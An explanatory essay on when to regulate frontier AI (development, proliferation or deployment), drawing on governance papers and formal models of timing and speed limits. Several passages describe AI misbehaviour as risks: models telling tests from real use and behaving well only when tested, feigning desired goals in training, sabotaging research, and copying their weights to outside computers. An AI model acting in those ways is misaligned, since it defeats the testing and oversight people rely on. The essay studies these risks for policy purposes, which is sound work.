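# When to regulate AI: controls on development, proliferation or deployment, and how judgements of risk shape the choice

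## The three stages of control and the claim about risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company policies that limit how people build, share and use AI systems. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anyone who wants to regulate such a model has to choose what to require and at what stage of the model's life the rule should apply. A government can restrict the building of the model, try to keep the model or the equipment it depends on from spreading to more countries and groups, or regulate only what companies and the public do with the finished product.

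These choices correspond to three stages. Development means building a model: assembling chips and data, training, and testing before release. Proliferation means the spread of a model, or of the means to build or run one, to more actors. Deployment means putting a model to use by releasing it to customers or the public. A rule on development or proliferation is a form of early control.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) say in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the people most worried about AI tend to want control at an earlier stage, much as with nuclear weapons, while most existing governance concerns deployment. Who favours early control, whether greater danger justifies it, and whether anyone can make it work are separate questions that are easily confused. A person may fear AI a great deal, think early control right in principle, and still doubt that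 inspectors could enforce it.

### From chips to copies

Developing a frontier model starts with chips and data, and regulators could control either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Pre-training, the first phase of training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Regulators could, for instance, require a licence to export these chips or to own them in bulk. Developers already filter their training data, and regulators could require them to remove material that contains dangerous knowledge.

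Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of them can run it. The obvious quantity to regulate here is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A government could cap it or require notice above a threshold. Developers then refine the raw model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. A rule here could specify how securely they must isolate the model during this process. According to the same experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a limit on pre-training alone leaves a growing part of the work unregulated.

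The developer tests the model between rounds of post-training. A regulator could specify the tests, send in its own examiners, or set a result at which work must stop. However, test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The developer's staff may start using the model before any customer does. Rules at that point could specify which employees may use it and whether it can access the company's code, the internet or other models.

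A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, in which case a regulator can demand filters and monitoring, and the company can still withdraw the model. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, which is deployment and proliferation at once. Nobody can then recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

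Keeping the weights secret does not stop all copying either. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads abilities but cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to imitate. A rule against copying would therefore have to cover the theft of weights, their publication, and the bulk collection of a model's outputs.

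One model went through much of this sequence in a few weeks of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, internal evaluations of a forthcoming model, Astra, left the company unable to rule out "Critical" hacking ability, a level that OpenAI defines in its own safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that from that day the company required extra monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at the Critical level and announced a release in which only a small group of testers would at first get its advanced hacking functions. Training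 of future versions had thus resumed before the release of the current one. Because a company works on several versions at a time, the order of the stages holds at best for a single version of a model.

### Internal use and release conditions

Internal use, a developer's own use of a model before or without release, fits neither development nor deployment well. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call it "internal deployment" and separate it from development, when the tool is not yet operational. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists it as a kind of deployment. This makes sense because the model is doing real work. But the work happens out of public view, and some of it is building the next model. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may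 be able to alter experimental code or launch training runs.

If a law defines "deployment" as sale or public release, a company can use a powerful model internally for years without triggering any duty. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be used outside them. They wrote in April 2025 that governance of such use "appears absent". That was a little too strong by January 2026, when Kwon and Casper pointed to new American state laws that expressly mention internal use. But they also found that rules for frontier models deal mainly with systems for outside users.

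A release condition is a duty, such as testing or approval, that a developer must meet before release. Although the developer must act early, the condition does not restrict training. A company that fails the test may keep the model, train it further and use it internally. OpenAI's policy for Critical models also controls development, because the company must have stronger safeguards in place while it builds such a model as well as before it releases one. Someone who supports compulsory testing before release has not agreed to a limit on training, so a count of opinions or laws that treats release conditions as early control will show much more support for early control than exists.

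### The classification and the claim

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort forms of governance by the stage at which a regime mainly tries to limit AI and by who mainly enforces the limits. The enforcers may be subnational (companies, professional bodies, non-profit groups), national or international. The three stages and three levels of enforcer give nine combinations.

| Stage | Subnational enforcement | National enforcement | International enforcement |
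|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional bodies set limits on research and ostracise those who break them | States cap the technology and retaliate against states that do not | An agency monitors development and has the authority to ensure compliance |
| Proliferation | Researchers restrain what they publish | States agree not to spread the technology and control exports | A single actor keeps exclusive control |
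| Deployment | Experts spread good practice | States set standards and licences for use | An international organisation regulates use |

Their example of international control over development is a proposed agency that would monitor all training runs above a compute threshold. For proliferation, they cite American export restrictions on ASML's lithography machines, the only ones that can print the most advanced chips. They class the European Union's AI Act as a control on deployment because it mainly regulates the deployment of certain kinds of AI. OpenAI's pause of August 2026 would count as subnational control over development because no state ordered it.

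A control at an "earlier" stage does not always take effect sooner. Proliferation comes second in the table, but a ban on exporting chips takes effect before the buyer has trained anything, while a rule on guarding weights takes effect after training. The chip ban also holds back development in the country that cannot buy the chips. Many measures belong in two rows, and Emery-Xu and colleagues classify each by its main one.

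The paper says that the choice of stage "depends in part on risk assessment", and that people who regard AI as "an imminent or existential danger" tend to call for control earlier in its development and production. Those who fear AI most tend to favour restricting or even banning the means of developing it, as well as limiting its use or spread. The paper cites no survey or tally of proposals to support this. A paragraph later, it claims more firmly that, all else equal, people who see AI as more dangerous "will" want more lines of defence (defence in depth) and so will favour acting as early as possible, while people who see less danger relative to the benefits will prefer to act only at deployment. This version also takes benefits into account, so two people may agree entirely about the danger and still choose different stages because one expects much more good from the technology.

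"In part" allows for the other influences that Emery-Xu and colleagues name. One is control over inputs. If a model needs scarce chips or machines, a regulator can use them to exert control early in the process. Another is the number of actors. Training takes vastly more computing power than operation, so far fewer organisations can build a frontier model than can run one, and a small group is often simpler to govern. A third is uncertainty about who will win a race. A company or state that cannot tell whether it will lead or trail may accept limits on everybody. Once it grows confident of winning, it may want less governance, or governance that keeps newcomers out, such as limits on the supply of inputs.

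These influences make the claim harder to test, because governments and companies may favour early control without being afraid of AI. For example, a government may back export controls because chips are easy to count, and a leading company may back them because they hamper its rivals.

### Five judgements inside a risk assessment

"Risk assessment" covers at least five judgements: how likely a harm is, how severe, how soon it may come, whether anyone could reverse it, and at which stage it arises. "Imminent" is a judgement about time, while "existential" is about severity and also reversibility, because extinction is permanent. Emery-Xu and colleagues join the two words with "or", so their claim covers both someone who expects a wave of AI-assisted fraud next year and someone who thinks AI might end humanity a century from now. The first may be content with rules on use, and the second may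 think there is time to gather evidence first.

The words "catastrophic" and "existential" describe the scale of a harm, and someone may still judge a harm of that scale very improbable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media, whereas the case for dangers from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. People who have read the same research can therefore differ widely in their estimates of the gravest harms.

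How soon a danger may come affects how long a regulator can spend learning about it before acting. This is one side of the Collingridge dilemma, in which early rules may miss the real risks, while late ones may come after the technology has reached people unwilling to accept them. Reversibility affects how serious a mistake is. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a published copy. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that, among states, a breach of limits on development is harder to detect and undo than a breach of limits on deployment.

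The stage at which a harm arises is perhaps the most neglected of the five, and it affects timing most directly. Election interference with faked video arises when people use a model. AI-assisted biological weapons become a danger when a capable model reaches people who would misuse it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also name dangers in development itself, and compare them to those of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. A rule that applies only at release cannot prevent harm during training, so a person who expects harm at that stage has a reason to favour early control even if the harm is moderate. If the danger lies in use, the same person may prefer late control even for a terrible harm, as long as they trust control over use to hold.

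People who hold one of these judgements often hold the others. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect AI to surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s, think the present course is likely to lead to extinction, and want governments to build the means for an international halt to frontier development. Their views fit the claim perfectly, but because they hold all the judgements at once, their example is weak evidence of which one leads to the policy. People who hold only some of these judgements would be more informative, such as those who expect grave harm but not soon, or who expect it soon but only through misuse.

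### Four claims in one

The claim about who favours which controls is descriptive, and the evidence for it comes from published proposals, surveys and votes. "Tend to" allows exceptions, so one person who fears AI but wants rules only on deployment does not refute it. It would be doubtful if, across many people, fear were unrelated to the stage they preferred to regulate, or if the link disappeared among people with the same stake in the race and the same view of what regulators can control. A survey that asks only whether respondents want "more regulation" cannot test the claim, because it does not show which stage they want regulated.

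Whether greater danger justifies earlier control is a separate question. Arguments bear on it, as do formal models of when delay or restriction is beneficial under stated assumptions, but counting how many people think so cannot settle it. The claim that governance now focuses mostly on deployment has to be checked against legal texts, by identifying the exact event that triggers each duty. That claim dates from 2024, and the same article includes an exception, since American export restrictions already applied to proliferation.

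As Emery-Xu and colleagues phrase it, the historical comparison with nuclear weapons concerns what frightened people wanted. What states then managed to restrict, whether by non-proliferation or by the international monopoly that some early planners hoped for, is a separate question. Even a close parallel in motives would not show whether inspectors can find a training run as they can find a uranium plant. The answer depends on technical measurement and on how the first attempts at control have gone.

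## Why greater danger may justify earlier control

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that greater danger justifies earlier control because of defence in depth, in which a later safeguard may catch what an earlier one missed. A government that acts only at release has one chance to stop a dangerous model. If it also regulates training and the security of the weights, it has two more. Three other arguments for early control are that some mistakes are irreversible, that some harm occurs before release, and that there are fewer developers than users to supervise. Each of the four arguments depends on something besides the size of the danger, and each has a counterargument.

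### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a model has to get past three safeguards to cause a disaster, and each safeguard fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the other two, all three fail 20% of the time, and the second and third add nothing. Most real cases lie somewhere between. For example, if a common cause disables all three 5% of the time, and the rest of each safeguard's failures are independent, all three fail about 5.4% of the time, nearly seven times the rate under full independence.

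Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. The paper then compares seven techniques for making models behave as intended with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. The three techniques that fit most easily into today's training methods share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three might fail if a model pretends during training to have the goals its developers want. The analysis is based on reasoning rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

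If they are right, a model with many technical safeguards may be much less safe than one would expect from their number, and a safeguard that fails for different reasons becomes more valuable. If three safeguards always fail together and leave a 20% risk, adding a fourth of the same kind leaves the risk at 20%, while adding an independent one that fails half the time cuts it to 10%. A limit on chips could be such a safeguard, since a model does not get its developer more chips by deceiving its testers.

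But legal controls can also fail together. A regulator might use one test of dangerous abilities to decide whether training may continue, how securely the company must guard the weights, and whether it may release the model. If the model recognises the test and behaves well during it, all three controls fail. Likewise, if every duty applies only above a certain amount of training compute, none covers a dangerous model trained with less.

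Defence in depth supports using several good, independent safeguards, but all of them could apply at deployment. It supports earlier safeguards only if they fail for different reasons from later ones, or if later ones might detect a problem too late for anyone to fix it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The premises of the argument from irreversibility are that some mistakes with AI are permanent and that the harm from waiting is mostly temporary. A government that holds a model back this year can allow it next year, but nobody can recall published weights.

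The model evaluator METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), extends the point to training. A company that stops selling or using a model ends the misuse, but one that stops training still has weights that somebody may steal. Deleting them helps only if nobody has already copied them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time even though the evidence improves, because by then intervention may no longer work.

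However, a ban can also be hard to undo. It creates an agency whose staff and budget depend on it, and it may protect established companies from new competitors, so both the agency and the companies have a reason to keep it. Some losses from delay are also permanent, such as the death of a patient whom a model awaiting approval could have helped save.

Parson, a scholar of environmental law, accepts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that governments may have to restrict some research before they know exactly what to restrict. But he wants controls that regulators can loosen as well as tighten when they learn more.

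Research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) offers some evidence that this is possible. In the 1970s biologists suspended certain experiments, assessed the risks, and resumed work under stricter laboratory rules. But Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the scientists always meant the halt to be temporary. A ban on AI that lasts until somebody proves the technology safe has no such natural end. Parson also warns against reading too much into the absence of a disaster, since the biologists may have judged the risk well or may have been lucky.

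### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, when people can still control a technology, they know too little about the harm it may do to society to justify restricting it, but once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

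In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time the trouble was clear, the car had become entrenched, which means that people could not change it without changing many other technologies that depended on it. Parson adds that a widely used technology has acquired supporters who profit from it and resist controls.

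The dilemma as a whole supports neither advocates of early control, who can quote its second half, nor opponents, who can quote its first. Regulators who wait gain knowledge but lose control, and how worthwhile this trade-off is varies by technology (economists have built models of learning to work it out). Waiting too long and acting too soon both have precedents in computing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the rapid release of generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) notes that some early efforts to regulate cyber activities went too far. Greater danger makes late regulation more harmful, but it does not determine what regulators should restrict.

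Collingridge gave up on prediction and proposed controlling technology through decisions that people can easily correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they fix it. Genus and Stirling describe several of his methods, including keeping a range of technical options open and choosing many small installations over a few huge ones, even at some loss of efficiency. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice is wrong.

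He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle. A data centre for frontier training fits that description rather well. He also thought competition between companies or states makes it harder to change course, because rivals all try to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

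For AI, his standard supports some early controls and counts against others. A one-year pause on larger training runs, with a fixed end date, is easier to correct than publishing a dangerous model's weights. A permanent treaty ban may be harder to correct than a deployment rule that a parliament can amend in its next session. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes him as advocating rules that start early and adapt to new evidence.

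Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, identified a problem with this answer. The ability to correct a decision costs money, and Collingridge gave people no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Heavy spending on correctability makes sense only if the mistakes are likely to be severe, which has to be predicted. This objection seems right, and it means that Collingridge's approach still requires the judgement of risk he had hoped to avoid.

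However, Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car far better than their great-grandparents could forecast those of a petrol car. Parson similarly observes that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, and that regulators have dealt with such cases fairly well. AI can cause familiar harms, such as fraud with a cloned voice, but it could also cause harms with no close precedent, such as those from a model that works against its own developers. The dangers that people most often cite to justify early control are therefore among those that regulators understand least. Parson also lists AI among the technologies whose single name covers many different activities, so a broad prohibition can easily miss the dangerous ones and restrict others.

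### Harm before release

METR describes three ways a model might cause harm before any rule on release applies to it. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer's own employees could misuse the model. The model might also pursue goals nobody intended during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

Outsiders would probably be slow to notice problems with a model used only inside a company. When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers examine it and journalists write about it, but internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper, who make this argument, contrast internal use with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with drug trials, where companies must submit plans and results long before they sell anything. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies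 will find some flaws in their internal models only after something has gone wrong, though they admit this is speculative because outsiders can see so little.

METR does not estimate what share of the total danger arises before release. Some incidents in 2026 involved models that had not yet been released, but a handful of incidents cannot establish that share, least of all for catastrophes that have never occurred. METR says that for rules centred on release to make sense, AI would have to resemble cars or toys, with most of the risk coming from malicious users or mass adoption.

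People who expect much harm before a model is released don't necessarily want to limit training. METR mostly recommends earlier tests, better security for the weights, monitoring of internal use, and more disclosure. Only one of its recommendations concerns whether to train a model at all. It is that developers should try to forecast what a future model will be able to do, and should not build one that their safeguards cannot handle.

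### Few developers, but powerful ones

Parson's account of civil nuclear power and aviation supports the view that a few developers are easier to supervise than a mass of users. Severe accidents in these industries are rare and hard to predict, so the risks are poorly understood. Parson judges that control has still worked well, partly because competent organisations run a fairly small number of facilities, or highly standardised ones. He contrasts these industries with gene-editing kits that cost about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists own such kits, a government has largely lost its chance to control them, because it would have had to act during research.

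Frontier training looks more like the nuclear plant than the kit at present. How long this lasts depends on how fast capabilities spread.

But these few actors may be the hardest to regulate. Parson notes that strict safety rules for nuclear power met no significant political opposition because everybody recognised the danger. There is no such agreement about AI, and the leading companies and their home governments expect to gain a great deal from it. Companies are still easier to regulate than states. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that even a country without a leading AI industry can fine a multinational billions of dollars, but they also expect that states may try to catch up with the companies once governments see how powerful the technology is.

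States are much less likely to submit to intrusive inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, applies its intrusive monitoring largely to regional powers, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues the great powers have accepted nothing as invasive. AI poses a further problem where it overlaps with hacking. Inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less effective, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy and lose most of their value once a state reveals them to inspectors.

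Each evasion also matters more when a rule applies to only a few developers. A deployment rule may still prevent most of the harm if one user in a thousand evades it, but a limit on training may prevent very little if one of five frontier developers does.

### How likely must a catastrophe be?

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm and, without any rules, has probability *p*, so the expected harm is 1,000*p*. Of this, 40% arises before release, 20% through the spread of models and 40% in public use. A deployment rule that prevents half of the harm from public use cuts the total by 20%, to 800*p*.

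The government can now add a control on development. It costs 10 units and halves the remaining harm at every stage, because developers build fewer dangerous models. It therefore prevents an expected 400*p* units of harm, which exceeds its cost if *p* is above 2.5%.

If all the harm instead arises in public use and the deployment rule stops 90% of it, only 100*p* remains. The control on development then prevents 50*p*, and the threshold rises to 20%. Two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% would therefore reach opposite conclusions about early control if they disagreed about where the harm arises and how well the deployment rule works.

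| Where the harm arises | Share of harm in public use that the deployment rule stops | Expected harm left | Control on development pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% before release, 20% through spread, 40% in public use | 50% | 800*p* | 2.5% |
| 40% before release, 20% through spread, 40% in public use | 90% | 640*p* | 3.1% |
| All in public use | 50% | 500*p* | 4% |
| All in public use | 90% | 100*p* | 20% |

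A better deployment rule hardly affects the threshold for early control if the rule doesn't cover most of the harm, and where the harm arises matters less if the rule is mediocre. Early control stops being worthwhile only when a good deployment rule covers nearly all the harm.

In general, the threshold equals the loss caused by the early control divided by the product of three numbers: the size of the catastrophe, the share of harm that remains under the deployment rule, and the share of that remaining harm that the early control removes. Doubts about enforcement lower the estimate of the last number. If the control on development removed only a tenth of the remaining harm instead of half, the first threshold would rise from 2.5% to 12.5%. It would rise equally if the control caused a loss of 50 units instead of 10, perhaps by delaying useful medicines.

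Greater severity, by contrast, lowers the thresholds. For a catastrophe a thousand times as severe, they fall from 2.5% and 20% to 0.0025% and 0.02%. Someone concerned about extinction may therefore favour early control at probabilities that others would ignore, and may do so wherever the harm arises. But nobody can confidently distinguish a probability of 0.002% from one of 0.02%, so the calculation gives very little guidance at such stakes.

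In this example, a higher probability always strengthens the case for early control, but only because the control is assumed to reduce harm. A limit on careful developers may increase harm if it lets a careless one take the lead, and greater danger would then be a reason against the limit.

### If there is little time

The example above covers the size and probability of a catastrophe, but not its timing. If a catastrophe could happen within two years, that is a reason to act now rather than wait for better evidence, which may come only with the catastrophe itself.

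The nearness of the danger is a weaker reason to choose early control, because early controls take time to build. Governments would have to train inspectors, set up registers of chips and perhaps negotiate a treaty. If the control on development in the first version of the example had only a one in four chance of working in time, and the government had to pay for it either way, the expected benefit would fall from 400*p* to 100*p* and the threshold would rise from 2.5% to 10%. A person who comes to think that the danger is nearer may therefore have less reason than before to support a particular early control.

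Collingridge's dilemma also applies here, because a technology that threatens catastrophe within two years probably already has customers, investors and political allies, which make it harder to control.

A near danger strengthens the case for measures that a government can take with its existing powers, such as ordering a few companies to stop a training run. These measures may be crude, but Croy remarks that when a problem is pressing, a less flexible course can be as reasonable as a flexible one, or more so. He had technology developers in mind, and his examples are the race to the Moon and the search for a cure for AIDS. A regulator could reason in the same way and prefer a blunt halt now to an adjustable licensing scheme that takes four years to set up. However, a developer who fears losing a race can also use this reasoning to justify cutting back on safeguards.

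If an existential danger is thirty years away, governments have time to build an inspectorate and test it on small cases, and they have much less reason to stop training runs today than if the danger were imminent.

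## What formal models say about timing and speed

The worked example above gave a government one decision and fixed odds. In practice, a government that waits may learn how dangerous a technology is, and developers may use the time to make it safer. Economists and philosophers have built models that put a value on this time. These researchers disagree about when to wait, mainly because they assume that knowledge comes from different sources.

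### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology that speeds up growth but may do damage. Society learns about the damage over time, and adoption is hard to undo. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Firms do not follow this course if other people bear part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough, which is an argument for regulating different uses differently.

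One of their results is that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption, if the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains. As an invented example, suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings 1 unit of gains in the first year and a total of either 2 units (slow growth) or 10 units (fast growth) over all later years. If it is harmful, it causes equally large losses, and adopters cannot give it up.

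| Policy in the first year | Expected value, slow growth | Expected value, fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then adopt only if safe | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt everywhere | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Adopt in a tenth of the economy, learn the truth, then extend only if safe | 1.62 | 7.86 |

If society will learn the truth through the passage of time alone, it should adopt at once when growth is slow and wait when growth is fast. Waiting gives up one year of early gains in both cases, but the loss it may prevent is much larger when growth is fast.

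This result depends on the damage being proportional and permanent. If the damage were always 2 units, adopting at once would be better by 0.4 units at either rate of growth. If society could drop a harmful technology after a year, adopting at once would again be better, since society could lose at most the first year's unit.

The result also depends on people being able to learn about a technology's harms without using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model does not depend on anybody's decisions. Joshua Gans changed this assumption in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). If people discover harm only by using a technology, delaying adoption also delays the knowledge that was supposed to justify the delay. Gans concludes that such learning generally favours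 faster adoption, particularly if adoption can be reversed.

The last two rows of the table show that waiting a year without learning anything is worse than adopting everywhere at once. But partial adoption also allows learning, and under fast growth a trial in a tenth of the economy is worth almost as much as free knowledge.

A trial is useful only if society can survive the harm it reveals. A limited release can show how often criminals use a model for fraud, but it cannot safely show whether a model would escape human control. A trial may also miss harm that appears only at full scale or after many years. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for moderate harms that arise in deployment, and it does not easily apply to extinction.

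In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans asks when a regulator should influence research on two competing lines without knowing which may prove harmful. He finds that markets concentrate too much research on the leading line, and that making developers liable for harm afterwards usually works better than restricting research beforehand. Which approach works better depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Restricting research beforehand may close off the line that would have proved safe. However, liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and it could not be enforced after human extinction.

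### A speed limit for an uncertain regulator

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a firm chooses the level of a technology in each period and can never lower it. The firm learns by doing, as the level rises, and by waiting, as time passes. Learning by doing risks permanently scaling up something dangerous, while learning by waiting delays the technology's benefits. The two may interact, for example when a side effect of a high level becomes visible only after enough time.

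The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator cannot tell what else the firm may have learned. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society, because it does not bear all the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator's best tool in this model is an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum level for each period. The firm can choose any level up to that maximum without paying a tax. The regulator sets the maximum at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. It may raise the next period's maximum after good news or leave it unchanged after bad news.

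"Best" here means that the rule has the highest guaranteed value for society, whatever the firm learns and however keen on risk it is. The idea behind the proof is that the firm may know nothing the regulator does not. In that case the regulator can do no better than choose the level itself, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that choice.

The speed limit achieves this guarantee. If the firm goes up to the limit, society gets exactly what the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stays below it, the firm must have a reason to hold back despite its appetite for risk. That reason applies even more strongly to a more cautious society, so society does at least as well as it would have at the limit.

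A tax lacks this protection. In their 2024 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a firm under a steady tax on research may keep getting just enough good news to continue, even though a regulator with the same news would stop. They call this "weak optimism", and in the worst case society's losses are unbounded. The danger arises naturally when the harms are rare disasters, because each year without one makes the firm slightly more confident.

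Among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would still want to keep later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may change its behaviour now to influence the later one.

The argument would fail if the firm were more cautious than society. A company might hold back a safe and valuable medical tool because it cannot charge for most of the benefit, and its delay would then not be evidence of danger. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the possibility that a limit lets a less careful rival take the lead. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who could monitor and enforce it.

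In June 2026 they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because people had since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which had not caused significant harm. This is a reasonable use of experience, but it's also the kind of inference they warned about in their earlier paper for cases where disasters are rare.

Koh and Sanguanmoo treat development and deployment as one scale, on which the "level" could be the training compute behind a model or the number of people who use it. Their theorem holds without distinguishing the two, but lawmakers have to distinguish them, and a single number cannot represent a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use.

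### The danger of a step and the danger of a state

Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the danger differently, following Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far the developer advances, not on how fast. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model is running.

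If a developer takes three years over an advance instead of one, the step hazard (the danger from the advance itself) is the same, but the state hazard (the danger from existing models, which accumulates over time) is greater. Slowing down therefore increases the total danger unless somebody uses the time to make models safer. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the existing model remains dangerous.

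Step hazard arises in development, while state hazard arises in both internal use and deployment. In Gan's formula, state hazard depends on the model's capability and the amount of safety knowledge, but not on the number of customers. A rule that keeps customers from using a finished model therefore helps only if the developer uses the freed computing power for safety research. Ignoring the number of customers makes sense for the catastrophe Gan has in mind, an irreversible loss of human control, but would make much less sense for fraud or other misuse by customers.

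In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against both kinds of danger. The hazard in a given month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−*S*)

so each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves it.

In Gan's model, the regulator wants to promise that hazard will always stay below a ceiling and that regulation will delay no advance by more than 12 months, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, so he derives a value from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

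The group expects that, without regulation, it would take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the probability of catastrophe in this period at 75%, and thinks this would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that scheme as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the fall (the "fitted" productivity). The group's forecasts are judgements, and treating the scheme as a pause is Gan's own assumption.

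The calculation starts from the last and most capable model. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, a rate that implies about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so the hazard is about 57 times too high. To reduce it by that factor, the lab needs

*S* ≥ ln 57 ≈ 4.05

or about 5.8 halvings. If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, at the fitted productivity it would add 0.236 to *S* each month, so one halving would take 2.9 months. The whole task would take at least

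4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The regulator allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research has only a fraction *a* of the fitted productivity, the task takes 17.2 ÷ *a* months, which fits into 30 only if *a* is at least 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, the task would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

Even 0.57 is too optimistic, since a lab that spends everything on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore describes a policy a lab could follow. The lab uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of the total instead of half, and continue safety research with the rest. The lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Gan's results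 do not show whether any policy would succeed between 0.57 and 0.69.

At the fitted productivity, the policy reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 2%. At the productivity bound of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability. Under the policy, customers receive no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had.

In this calculation, the time needed depends less on how dangerous the final model is than on how productive safety research is. If the model were twice as dangerous, the lab would need one more halving, or another 2.9 months of full effort. If safety research were half as productive, the lab would need another 17 months. Two people may therefore disagree by a factor of two about the danger and still roughly agree on how long to wait, provided they agree on how productive safety research is.

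A large disagreement about danger still matters. Gan cites forecasters who put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the probability at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, with the same ceiling and everything else unchanged, the minimum productivity in Gan's formula would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35. (In his own variants the ceiling becomes stricter as the probability falls, so the minimum stays the same.)

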